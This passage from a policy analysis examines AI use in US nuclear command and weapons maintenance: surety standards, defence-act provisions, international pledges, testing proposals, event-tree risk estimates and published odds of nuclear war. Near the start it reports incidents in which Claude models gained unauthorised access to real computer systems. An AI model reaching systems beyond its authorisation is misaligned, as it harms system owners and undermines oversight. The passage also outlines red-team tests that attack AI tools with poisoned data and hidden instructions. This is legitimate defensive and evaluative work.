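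Defensive tools also need wide access, which makes their failures more serious. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to a notice posted with Amodei's statement. On an NC3 network, even an authorised action, such as rerouting traffic, could block the same messages an attacker wanted to block.

To show a net gain in security, Strategic Command would have to count both the intrusions the AI tool stops and those it makes possible. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year by existing routes, and 10 succeed without the tool but 5 with it. If they also make 20 attempts through the tool itself and 5 succeed, the total is still 10. A test of only the existing routes would show successful attacks falling by half.

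The command could get these numbers from exercises in which a friendly team attacks similar networks with and without the tool, and is free to attack the tool itself. It would need to record how long each intrusion went unnoticed, how many false alarms the staff had to investigate, and what the intruders reached, since one intrusion that delayed an emergency message would matter more than dozens that exposed travel claims.

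## What rules and tests apply before AI is used?

The strictest US tests cover nuclear weapons and the equipment that can arm, launch or release them. Most of the AI described so far only advises people, and software of that kind faces much looser rules, many of which have not been written yet.

### Nuclear surety in numbers

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the chance that a US warhead detonates by accident before it receives the signals that prepare it for use. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Under a related rule, if the conventional explosive inside the warhead goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds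 of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile. If each only just met the first limit, the chance of any of them detonating by accident in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about 1 in 270,000.

Engineers cannot confirm a one-in-a-billion limit by testing whole weapons, because that would take about three billion trials without a failure. Instead, they build several barriers and test each one. A "strong link" is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that fails in a fire before the heat can damage the strong link, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. If three barriers fail independently, each once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion times.

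The weapons laboratories show that the warhead design meets the limits. The military services certify the aircraft, missiles, handling equipment and software that connect to the warhead. Safety groups with members from more than one agency review each complete weapon system before it enters service and periodically afterwards. The people who handle weapons must also pass continuing checks on their health and conduct.

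Software has been part of this for decades. For the programs that control the most critical functions, the Air Force uses analysts independent of the developer to search the code for any way it could help cause an unauthorised or accidental launch.

### Why the limits suit switches better than learning software

A switch fails because of heat, shock, corrosion or stray current, and engineers can measure how much of each it can withstand. Software fails when it receives an input it handles badly, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. A neural network that made no mistakes in a million peacetime tests could fail on the first day of a war, when its inputs look different.

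Independent analysts also can't search a neural network line by line, as they can ordinary code. Updates are also a problem because certification applies to a particular version, and retraining a model creates a new version. The Air Force could certify a frozen model, which would keep the tested version in place but not make it easier to inspect.

The best way to use AI near a weapon is to make sure the weapon's safety doesn't depend on it. If the strong link, a physical barrier that blocks electrical signals, stays open whatever the software does, engineers don't need to know how often the software is wrong. This works for accidental detonation, but no comparable barrier stops a bad recommendation from persuading a person.

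Most support tools probably fall outside surety certification because they don't touch the weapon, which is also why they seem safe. If the agent the Air Force wants for the Minuteman III gave a wrong replacement date for a battery, the new battery would still need certification. Certification therefore protects well against a maintenance tool causing an accidental detonation, but much less well against a missile failing to work because the tool never flagged the battery. Such a missile would fail the "always" requirement, and only routine testing of the missile would reveal the problem.

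These tools do need authority to operate, the security approval that Cotton complained was slow. That approval mainly covers whether the computer system is secure, and a secure system can still produce a wrong forecast.

### What US law requires

Congress addressed nuclear AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI could help protect warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of warheads. It then sets a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names are the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

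The section sets no test, deadline or penalty, and it puts no office in charge. It protects human action only in the steps after the president decides, such as a crew turning keys, and not in the steps that lead to the decision.

The act for fiscal year 2026 is more practical but isn't specific to nuclear weapons. Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined.

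They also criticise the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes research systems not yet in operational use. For nuclear forces, a cut-off based on the number of users tends to exempt the tools that most need assessment. A tool that 40 planners use to prepare nuclear options would not need the assessment required by January 2028 for a chatbot that 50,000 people use for travel claims. The framework may still apply to smaller systems in some form, but the act doesn't make this clear. The act also doesn't cover the warhead laboratories and plants, which belong to the Department of Energy.

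According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI systems the Pentagon uses, including protection against corrupted training data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires security standards for contractors. When the Pentagon imposes these standards, it must weigh how much they would slow down AI against how much they would reduce risks to national security.

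Hegseth seems to have already settled that trade-off in favor of speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo covers the whole department and gives no figures for either risk. Moving fast may well be right for office software, but it would be a poor rule for a warning system.

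### The proposals for fiscal year 2027

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the next defence act by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own by 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would replace a policy that any president can drop with a law that only Congress can repeal. It would also rule out the fully autonomous nuclear warfighting in which Ford sees "some logic". But it would change current practice little, because no US official has publicly proposed letting a machine decide.

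A second provision of the draft, which might matter more from day to day, would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation safety depends heavily on such reports, since near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A nuclear repository could record cases where an AI tool dropped a caveat and an analyst happened to notice.

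To be useful for comparing tools, the repository would also need to record how much staff use each one. Suppose one tool has 12 reported failures in 100,000 uses and another has 3 in 1,000. The second has fewer reported failures, but its failure rate is 25 times as high. Staff would also have to report honestly. A unit that reports many near misses may be careless or may just be more willing to admit them, and if a commander punishes units for high counts, they will soon report fewer near misses.

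The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the administration had asked for a two-thirds cut to that office's budget. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

The House committee left more to the Pentagon. Its draft would order the department to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover software that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". Nuclear planners would use AI to suggest options, and the House wording fits that use better than the Senate's ban does. A tool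 that only orders spare parts would not be covered. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that the restrictions will stay in place after the tools have improved.

A separate proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would go further than either draft. It would bar operational use of AI it classes as "high-consequence" until a very senior official confirmed in writing that the system had passed realistic tests. The official would also need to see a list of known limitations, a way to override the system, a fallback in case it failed, and logs for later investigation. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

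The bill's definition of high-consequence AI mentions NC3 and "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", which could include the Minuteman III agent. But the list of uses that the secretary would have to put in this category includes selecting nuclear targets and omits logistics, so the secretary could probably decide that a maintenance tool didn't qualify. The Senate committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

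None of these proposals was law on 8 December 2026. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 8 December both chambers released new versions that still differed (Aviation Week, 2026, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). The Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including temporary government funding (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one too. Until it does, the acts for 2025 and 2026 remain in force.

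### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the president", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024). This is broader than section 1638 because "informing" includes the work that produces the president's understanding of events. The policy still applied in early 2026.

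In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge, which also covered informing and carrying out decisions. In its AI strategy that year, Britain added that its nuclear weapons would remain under human political control whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

China's commitment is narrower. When Xi and Biden met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not address the information used to make that decision. The statement was still notable because China had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States.

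Russia joined neither statement. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should stay in control but insisted that each state should choose how. The Soviet-built Perimeter system makes Russia's silence more worrying because it suggests that Moscow has seen some use for automation in retaliation, though it doesn't show that Russia plans to give the decision to AI.

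In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In late 2025 more than 110 states supported a resolution on AI in nuclear command that called for human control over such systems. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The United States had already promised human control in 2022, so its vote did not reject that principle. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so the 2025 vote mostly shows that states without nuclear weapons want a say and that the two states with most of the weapons prefer to set their own rules.

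None of these promises includes inspection, and it is hard to see how inspection would work. An inspector can count missile silos, but software may play very different roles in two command centres that look identical. To prove it was keeping its promise, a government would have to reveal how its command system works, which would help an attacker.

### A human decision based only on AI

Suppose that during a crisis one AI system combines satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports into a one-page assessment that an attack is probably under way. A second system drafts three responses and ranks them. A duty officer reads the page, sees nothing obviously wrong and forwards it. The president has eight minutes, reads the page, picks the first option and confirms the order with the codes, without anyone in this chain having looked at the original data.

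The missile crews would not catch a mistake in the assessment, because they check whether an order is authentic, not whether the reasons for it are true.

| Rule or pledge | What people must control | Does it allow this example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1638 (2024) | Carrying out the president's decision | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Senate committee's proposed ban (2026) | The decision to launch or detonate | Yes, because the AI only advised |
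| US policy, and the joint pledge with Britain and France (2022) | Informing and carrying out the decision | Unclear |

The last row depends on whether the duty officer counts as the human in the loop. A government could argue that a person approved the assessment before it reached the president. A critic could reply that the officer had about a minute to check it and no means of finding an error. The pledge doesn't settle this, and neither does the definition used here, because "a person must act" could mean a careful check or a single click, and automation bias makes the single click more likely.

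In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, argued that it isn't clear what meaningful human control is if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has left them so little time that they need AI to keep up.

A more specific promise would help. A government could require that, before any assessment of an attack reaches the president, a named officer confirms the warning directly with at least two sensor sites that rely on different physics. The example would break that rule. The Arms Control Association makes a related proposal to keep warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. Either rule would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. A minute or so seems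 a reasonable delay, at least for a country whose submarines could retaliate later.

### Testing the tool together with its users

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes the same three kinds of tests for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in warhead maintenance.

The first test measures how often a model confidently states falsehoods. Public scores aren't enough, because a model may do well on general knowledge and badly on missile telemetry. Testers would need realistic military data, some of it classified.

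For the second, people would use the tool in conditions close to real ones, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The difference could be large. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 2 percent of its summaries, and rested officers catch 90 percent of these errors while officers at the end of a night shift catch 70 percent. The share of summaries with an uncaught error then rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. A test with rested officers would have underestimated the problem by a factor of three, even though the software was exactly the same. (These figures are only illustrative.)

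The third is a simulated attack on the tool, using methods such as corrupted training data or instructions hidden in a document. The testers would watch how both the software and the operators respond, since an operator who notices something odd and switches to the manual procedure can make up for a weak filter.

The memo sensibly asks for stricter oversight where a failure could contribute to escalation. It treats modelling how warheads age as lower risk, although an insecure model could still leak weapon data. But it doesn't propose pass marks, so an office can run all three tests, get bad results and deploy the tool anyway.

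The memo also gives much of the work to organisations that want the tools. Strategic Command would help write the framework and then apply it, alongside the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees AI testing but also promotes AI's use. Involving them makes sense because nobody else knows the operational conditions as well. The memo would also add that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body through which the Pentagon and the Department of Energy agree on weapon requirements. This would bring in expertise that the council lacks, but it would not add independence.

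The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal deals better with that weakness. It calls for every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These periodic, independent reviews check a whole nuclear force for ways its weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can validate them adequately. The organisation argues that AI may have made both assumptions wrong.

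Such reviews have led to changes. Many people inside the American nuclear system had known for decades that a submarine crew had the physical means to launch its missiles by itself, but it took outsiders to get this changed. In the early 1990s a panel under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, examined American safeguards. The Navy later changed its procedures so that a crew needs a code from outside the boat to launch.

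A review every few years is too infrequent to examine each new version of a model, but it could check whether somebody repeats the tests after every update and whether a bad result has ever stopped a deployment. Reviewers could also trace one AI output through the system to see who relies on it. That would show whether a forecast made for ordering spare parts had been used in a strike plan, which a test of the forecasting tool alone would miss.

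Ordinary maintenance tools may need only a light version of these rules and tests. But the Arms Control Association warns that success with maintenance and logistics could create unjustified optimism about using AI in nuclear operations. An office that approves a tool because it worked elsewhere should therefore check whether the earlier job was similar.

### Does any rule require proof of a benefit?

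If an official claims that AI saves time or improves decisions, none of these laws, bills or proposals requires them to measure the gain against a baseline. Nuclear surety deals only with limiting danger. Section 1638 lists more efficient planning as an opportunity but doesn't require evidence of it. The framework under section 1533 will include performance standards, but a tool can meet a standard and still be no better than the method it replaces. Gillibrand's bill would require tests of effectiveness, but not a comparison with current practice.

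Section 1513 is the only section that calls for weighing costs and benefits. It treats slower AI development as a cost of security rules, so the Pentagon has to consider whether those rules are worth the delay, but it doesn't have to show that the delayed AI is worth having.

The closest thing to a requirement for evidence is section 1509 of the 2026 act. It withholds some money from a programme to link sensors and commanders across the armed services until the Pentagon provides a framework for "guiding investments and measuring progress", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. This matters for nuclear forces because the programme aims to connect with NC3 where appropriate. But the Pentagon could measure progress by the number of systems it has connected, which would not show whether commanders make better decisions.

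The team writing the section 1533 framework has until June 2027, so it could fix this without a new law. It could ask anyone proposing an AI tool to state the expected gain, the current performance, and the measurement period and method, and to report the result after a year. For a tool that saves 20 people an hour a week, a one-page form would be enough. The team should also apply the requirement to nuclear tools with fewer than 500 users, because the cut-off would otherwise exempt many of the tools closest to a launch decision.

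## Can the added risk of nuclear use be estimated?

US surety rules limit the chance that a warhead detonates by accident, but no equivalent rule covers the chance that a false report leads a president to order a launch. Researchers have proposed a numerical limit on that chance for command systems that use AI. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets the limit, which is useful for comparing designs, but nobody can show that the total probability they calculate is right.

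### From reactors to nuclear command

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting. They instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of failures, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes. Engineers drawing one may discover that two pumps meant to back each other up share a power cable.

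American regulators originally required duplicate safety features without estimating how likely each accident was, and they were slow to adopt such estimates, as Saltini and Pan (2024) recount in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The Reactor Safety Study estimated accident probabilities in 1975, and investigators recommended wider use of the method after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation.

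The method can also give warning of an accident that has never happened. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft.

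Saltini and Pan want governments to apply this approach to nuclear command by agreeing that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use, and then setting a measurable limit. Their example is less than 1 accidental launch in 10 million years, ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark. "Accidental" here includes a launch that a leader orders after believing a false warning. A human-in-the-loop pledge, by contrast, requires a person to be present but sets no standard for how often that person must catch an error.

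### An event tree for false threat data

Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins when an AI system invents threat data. An automatic check may correct the data. If it doesn't, operators may compare them with the original sensor readings. If the operators also fail, the false threat reaches the leaders, who may or may not launch. The yearly rate of accidental launches by this route is

*r* = *F* × *a* × *b* × *c*

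where *F* is the number of false threats a year, *a* is the chance that the automatic check misses one, *b* is the chance that operators then accept it, and *c* is the chance that leaders then launch. Saltini and Pan give no numbers, so those in the table are only illustrative.

| Step | Operators check the sensors themselves | Operators rely on the same AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False threat data arise | 0.1 times a year | 0.1 times a year |
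| The automatic check misses them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators accept them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launches per year | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 million |

The first design comfortably meets the target. The second is fifty times more dangerous and misses the target by a factor of five, although both have the same number of safeguards and a human in the loop. The operators in the second design may be just as careful, but they fail more often because their screens show the same error that got past the automatic check.

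The word "then" in the definitions of *b* and *c* is therefore important. The operators' error rate used in the tree must be their rate in cases that the automatic check has already missed, rather than their average rate. Those cases are likely to be the convincing ones.

Leaders may not be independent either. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI across the command system may create false confidence in the information that reaches them. If a polished, apparently well-supported report made leaders launch 1 time in 10, the second design would cause an accidental launch every 20,000 years on average, 500 times as often as the target allows.

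The limit also applies to all starting events combined, so a full assessment would need further trees for a corrupted message, a misread exercise, a network intruder and other events. Ten trees, each with the same result as the first design, would together reach the limit.

### Why testing cannot confirm the target

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing an accidental launch in any year. The chance that it runs for *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, testers need enough failure-free years to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which works out at about

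*n* = 3 / *p*

For a target of 1 in 10 million, *n* is 30 million years. A thousand identical systems would each have to run for 30,000 years without an accidental launch.

Simulation can shorten this. If a computer could replay a year of warning data in an hour, 3,500 computers could replay 30 million years in about a year. But the simulated years would contain only the kinds of fault the programmers had thought of, and the responses of operators and leaders can't be sped up.

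Testing each step separately is much easier. Confirming that the automatic check misses no more than 1 false threat in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss. Testing the operators to the same standard would also take about 300 trials, as long as the testers use false threats that the automatic check has already missed. Getting 300 of those from ordinary false threats would take about 30,000. An exercise programme could instead collect or design faults that the check misses, though some faults in real use would still be unlike any in the collection.

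The last step has no such solution, because to confirm that leaders would launch no more than 1 time in 1,000, testers would need 3,000 trials in which a president believed the attack might be real. So at least one number in the tree must come from judgement, and the total is proportional to that number.

### Published estimates of nuclear war

Several researchers have estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war without considering AI in particular. Their results show how much such estimates depend on judgement.

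Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published an early estimate in 2008. He put the rate of events that could start a crisis at 6 percent a year, the chance that one becomes a major crisis at about a third, and the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use a year. He estimated the chance of a full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, and called this a lower bound because it covered only one kind of failure.

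Hellman later used a simpler argument to estimate the risk of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. A rate of 10 percent is probably too high, because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1 percent is probably too low, because it would imply that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would include 15 crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

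The lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that President Kennedy put the chance of war between 1 in 3 and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of escalation at no more than 1 in 100. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly produce a war at Kennedy's lower figure, but the chance is only 14 percent at 1 in 100, and 0.1 percent a year then no longer looks too low. Hellman has good reasons for siding with Kennedy, including the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines that American destroyers were forcing to surface. Neither man knew about the torpedoes when he made his estimate.

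Current events can change such estimates greatly. Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) compares the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 percent to about 17 percent a year.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the most detailed of these models. It covers only a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false warning, which makes it the closest to the risk that AI might add. Its fault tree follows the American sequence of conferences and treats the Russian system as equivalent. The model assumes that false alarms occur at random, at the rates recorded in the United States from 1977 to 1983. It puts the yearly probability of a crisis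 at 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, and the length of a crisis at 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, leaders may act on evidence from one kind of sensor instead of two.

The researchers gave each uncertain input a range, drew values at random and ran the model 10,000 times. The average result was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell by about half. Crises therefore account for roughly half of the modelled risk, although they take up less than 0.2 percent of the time. If this is roughly right, testing an AI tool only in peacetime conditions leaves out the conditions that produce about half of the risk.

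The weakest input is the chance that leaders launch once a false alarm reaches them. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a false alarm had reached leaders. A Norwegian scientific rocket alarmed Russian forces in 1995, and Russia did not launch. For events that have never happened, their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so a single case gives 1 in 3. That seems much too high for a calm year but may be about right for the worst day of a crisis. Replacing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 3 in the first event tree above raises the result from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 300,000, which is 33 times the target.

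In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, while a sample of the American public said 10 percent. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

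Williams and colleagues also convert earlier surveys to yearly rates. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. Scouras points out that the answers ran from 0 to 100 percent and that the survey had no controls for bias. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 12 experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

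| Estimate | Event | Method | Chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war, through one kind of failure | Chain of steps | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Major nuclear war | Upper and lower bounds | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false warning | Fault tree | Median 0.9%, average 2% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | Expert survey | 2.2% |
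| 2022 tournament, to 2050 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | Experts / superforecasters | 0.12% / 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million killed | Experts / superforecasters | 0.25% / 0.05% |

Some of the spread is reasonable, because one nuclear explosion is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. But Barrett and colleagues' median for inadvertent war between two countries is more than three times the experts' figure for all routes to war and all countries. They can both be right only if most inadvertent launches kill fewer than 10 million people, which is hard to believe given the size of the two countries' arsenals.

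Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 8 percent a year. Counting from 1955, as Hellman does, gives 71 years so far without a nuclear war and lowers the limit to about 4 percent. Every figure in the table is below that limit, so the historical record doesn't rule any of them out.

The superforecasters' estimates of the overall rate probably deserve the most weight because they have a record of accuracy, although they earned it on questions about more ordinary events that resolved within a few years. A reasonable range for the chance of a very large nuclear war seems to be between 0.05 and 1 percent a year.

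None of these estimates is precise enough to show the effect of an AI tool. The target of 1 in 10 million is 5,000 times smaller than even the superforecasters' 0.05 percent, so a tool that added that much risk would raise their figure only to 0.05001 percent. If Barrett and colleagues' median were correct, the risk without AI would already be 90,000 times the target. A government would then have to apply the target only to the risk that AI adds, because the total would exceed it however safe the tool was.

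### What the National Academies concluded

In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered a study of methods for assessing nuclear risk. The study's first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), does not estimate the chance of nuclear war. It concludes that there is little direct evidence for such an estimate, that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on, and that it is unclear how useful an overall figure would be for policy.

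The committee was more positive about narrower questions, such as how much a particular investment or design change would reduce a risk. It found that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. It also listed seven routes to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (when a third party draws two states into war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The event tree above covers part of the misinformed route and leaves out escalatory ones, such as a conventional strike that cuts an enemy's nuclear communications.

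The committee then examined classified work. Its follow-up report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found few efforts in the US government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a Strategic Command assessment called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. Analysts update it daily for each nuclear-armed adversary, and the commander sends the defense secretary a weekly summary. The assessment is qualitative, and Pentagon requirements limit it to deliberate threats from adversaries, excluding inadvertent and accidental launches and the effects of new technologies such as AI.

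Strategic Command may have widened the assessment since then. If it hasn't, its daily measure of nuclear risk would not cover dangers from the AI it wants to use to speed up its decisions. RAND, a research organisation, separately found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### What the calculation can miss

An event tree contains only the failures that somebody has thought of. In 1962, even a careful American analyst could have left nuclear torpedoes out of an event tree for the naval blockade of Cuba, because no American knew that the Soviet submarines carried them. The false attack warning at NORAD in 1979 came from a software test, which few people would have listed as a possible cause. Barrett and colleagues accept that missing failure modes may make their total too low, even though some of their inputs are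 probably too high. AI makes this problem worse, because a tree drawn for last year's model may omit an important way that the current model can fail.

People are also harder to model than pumps. Hellman notes that a pump either works or doesn't, while crises vary in severity and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. An operator who has seen fifty false alarms this month will treat the next one differently from one who has seen none. Saltini and Pan admit that the method is weak on human and organisational causes, and say this is why reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements, including layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

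Secrecy makes the risk harder for outsiders to estimate than for governments. Barrett and colleagues had to use thirty-year-old false-alarm rates because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s. Strategic Command has the current rates and could build a better model, but few outsiders could check it. Secrecy is a bigger problem for an international limit. Saltini and Pan argue that a rule about AI itself would be very hard to verify, but their own target would be no easier to verify, because each government would have to reveal how often its safeguards fail.

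People may also trust the number too much. "One in 100 million" looks like a measurement, and an office that wants to deploy a tool could present it as one. Williams and colleagues accept that figures can suggest more certainty than forecasters have, but words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 percent but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. The best protection is to publish the range and the assumptions with the number. In the first event tree, varying only the leaders' step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3 gives a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 300,000.

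Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find they can't quantify the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They say the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show that human-control pledges are inadequate. This slightly overstates what governments would learn from a failed calculation, which would usefully show only that nobody knows whether the pledges are adequate.

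### Ranking designs without trusting the total

These objections matter much less when the method is used to compare two designs. In the event tree, relying on the same AI made an accidental launch fifty times more likely. That ratio doesn't depend on how often false threats arise, the automatic check fails or leaders launch, because those numbers are the same in both designs and cancel out. If false threats arose once a year and leaders launched 1 time in 3, the two totals would be about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 600. Both would be far above the target, but the ratio would still be fifty.

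To make the second design as safe as the first, its AI would have to cut false threats fifty-fold. Even a tenfold cut would leave accidental launches five times as likely as under the first design. Giving operators direct access to the sensors would reduce the risk by more than that tenfold cut, and it requires no advance in AI.

Barrett and colleagues used their model to compare two ways of reducing the risk. They found that if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both countries instead lowered their alert levels half of the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. Moving the submarines would still reduce the risk more even if all three numbers were ten times too high.

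Comparisons can be wrong too. The ratio of fifty applies if the change affects only the operators, but it would be too low if leaders also became more trusting. A ranking can also reflect the method rather than the risk. In Barrett and colleagues' model, halving the number of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half. This is mainly because they use the number of alarms that didn't escalate to estimate how often alarms do, so fewer alarms leave less evidence that escalation is rare. The model would therefore understate the benefit of an AI filter that removed harmless alarms. The method can't easily rank a design that causes fewer false alarms against one that misses fewer attacks, since that also depends on how bad each error would be.

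Records from daily use can show that a tree is wrong long before any disaster. The numbers in the first design imply that false threat data should get past the automatic check about once in 1,000 years. If staff log one such case in the first year, it is far more likely that the numbers are wrong than that the staff were very unlucky. Concorde's burst tyres were evidence of this kind. A nuclear command could collect such evidence by recording every false threat, which safeguard stopped it, and whether the people who stopped it had looked at anything other than the AI's output.

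## How can efficiency gains be weighed against that risk?

Within a year of introducing an AI tool, an agency can measure how many hours the tool saves, but it can't measure a change in the chance of nuclear war in the same way, so it can't subtract the added risk from the savings. It can instead calculate how much added risk the savings would justify, then judge whether the tool could plausibly add that much.

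### Break-even probability

Suppose a tool saves *S* dollars a year and a nuclear war would cost *L*. The savings equal the expected loss if the tool raises the yearly chance of war by

*p* = *S* / *L*

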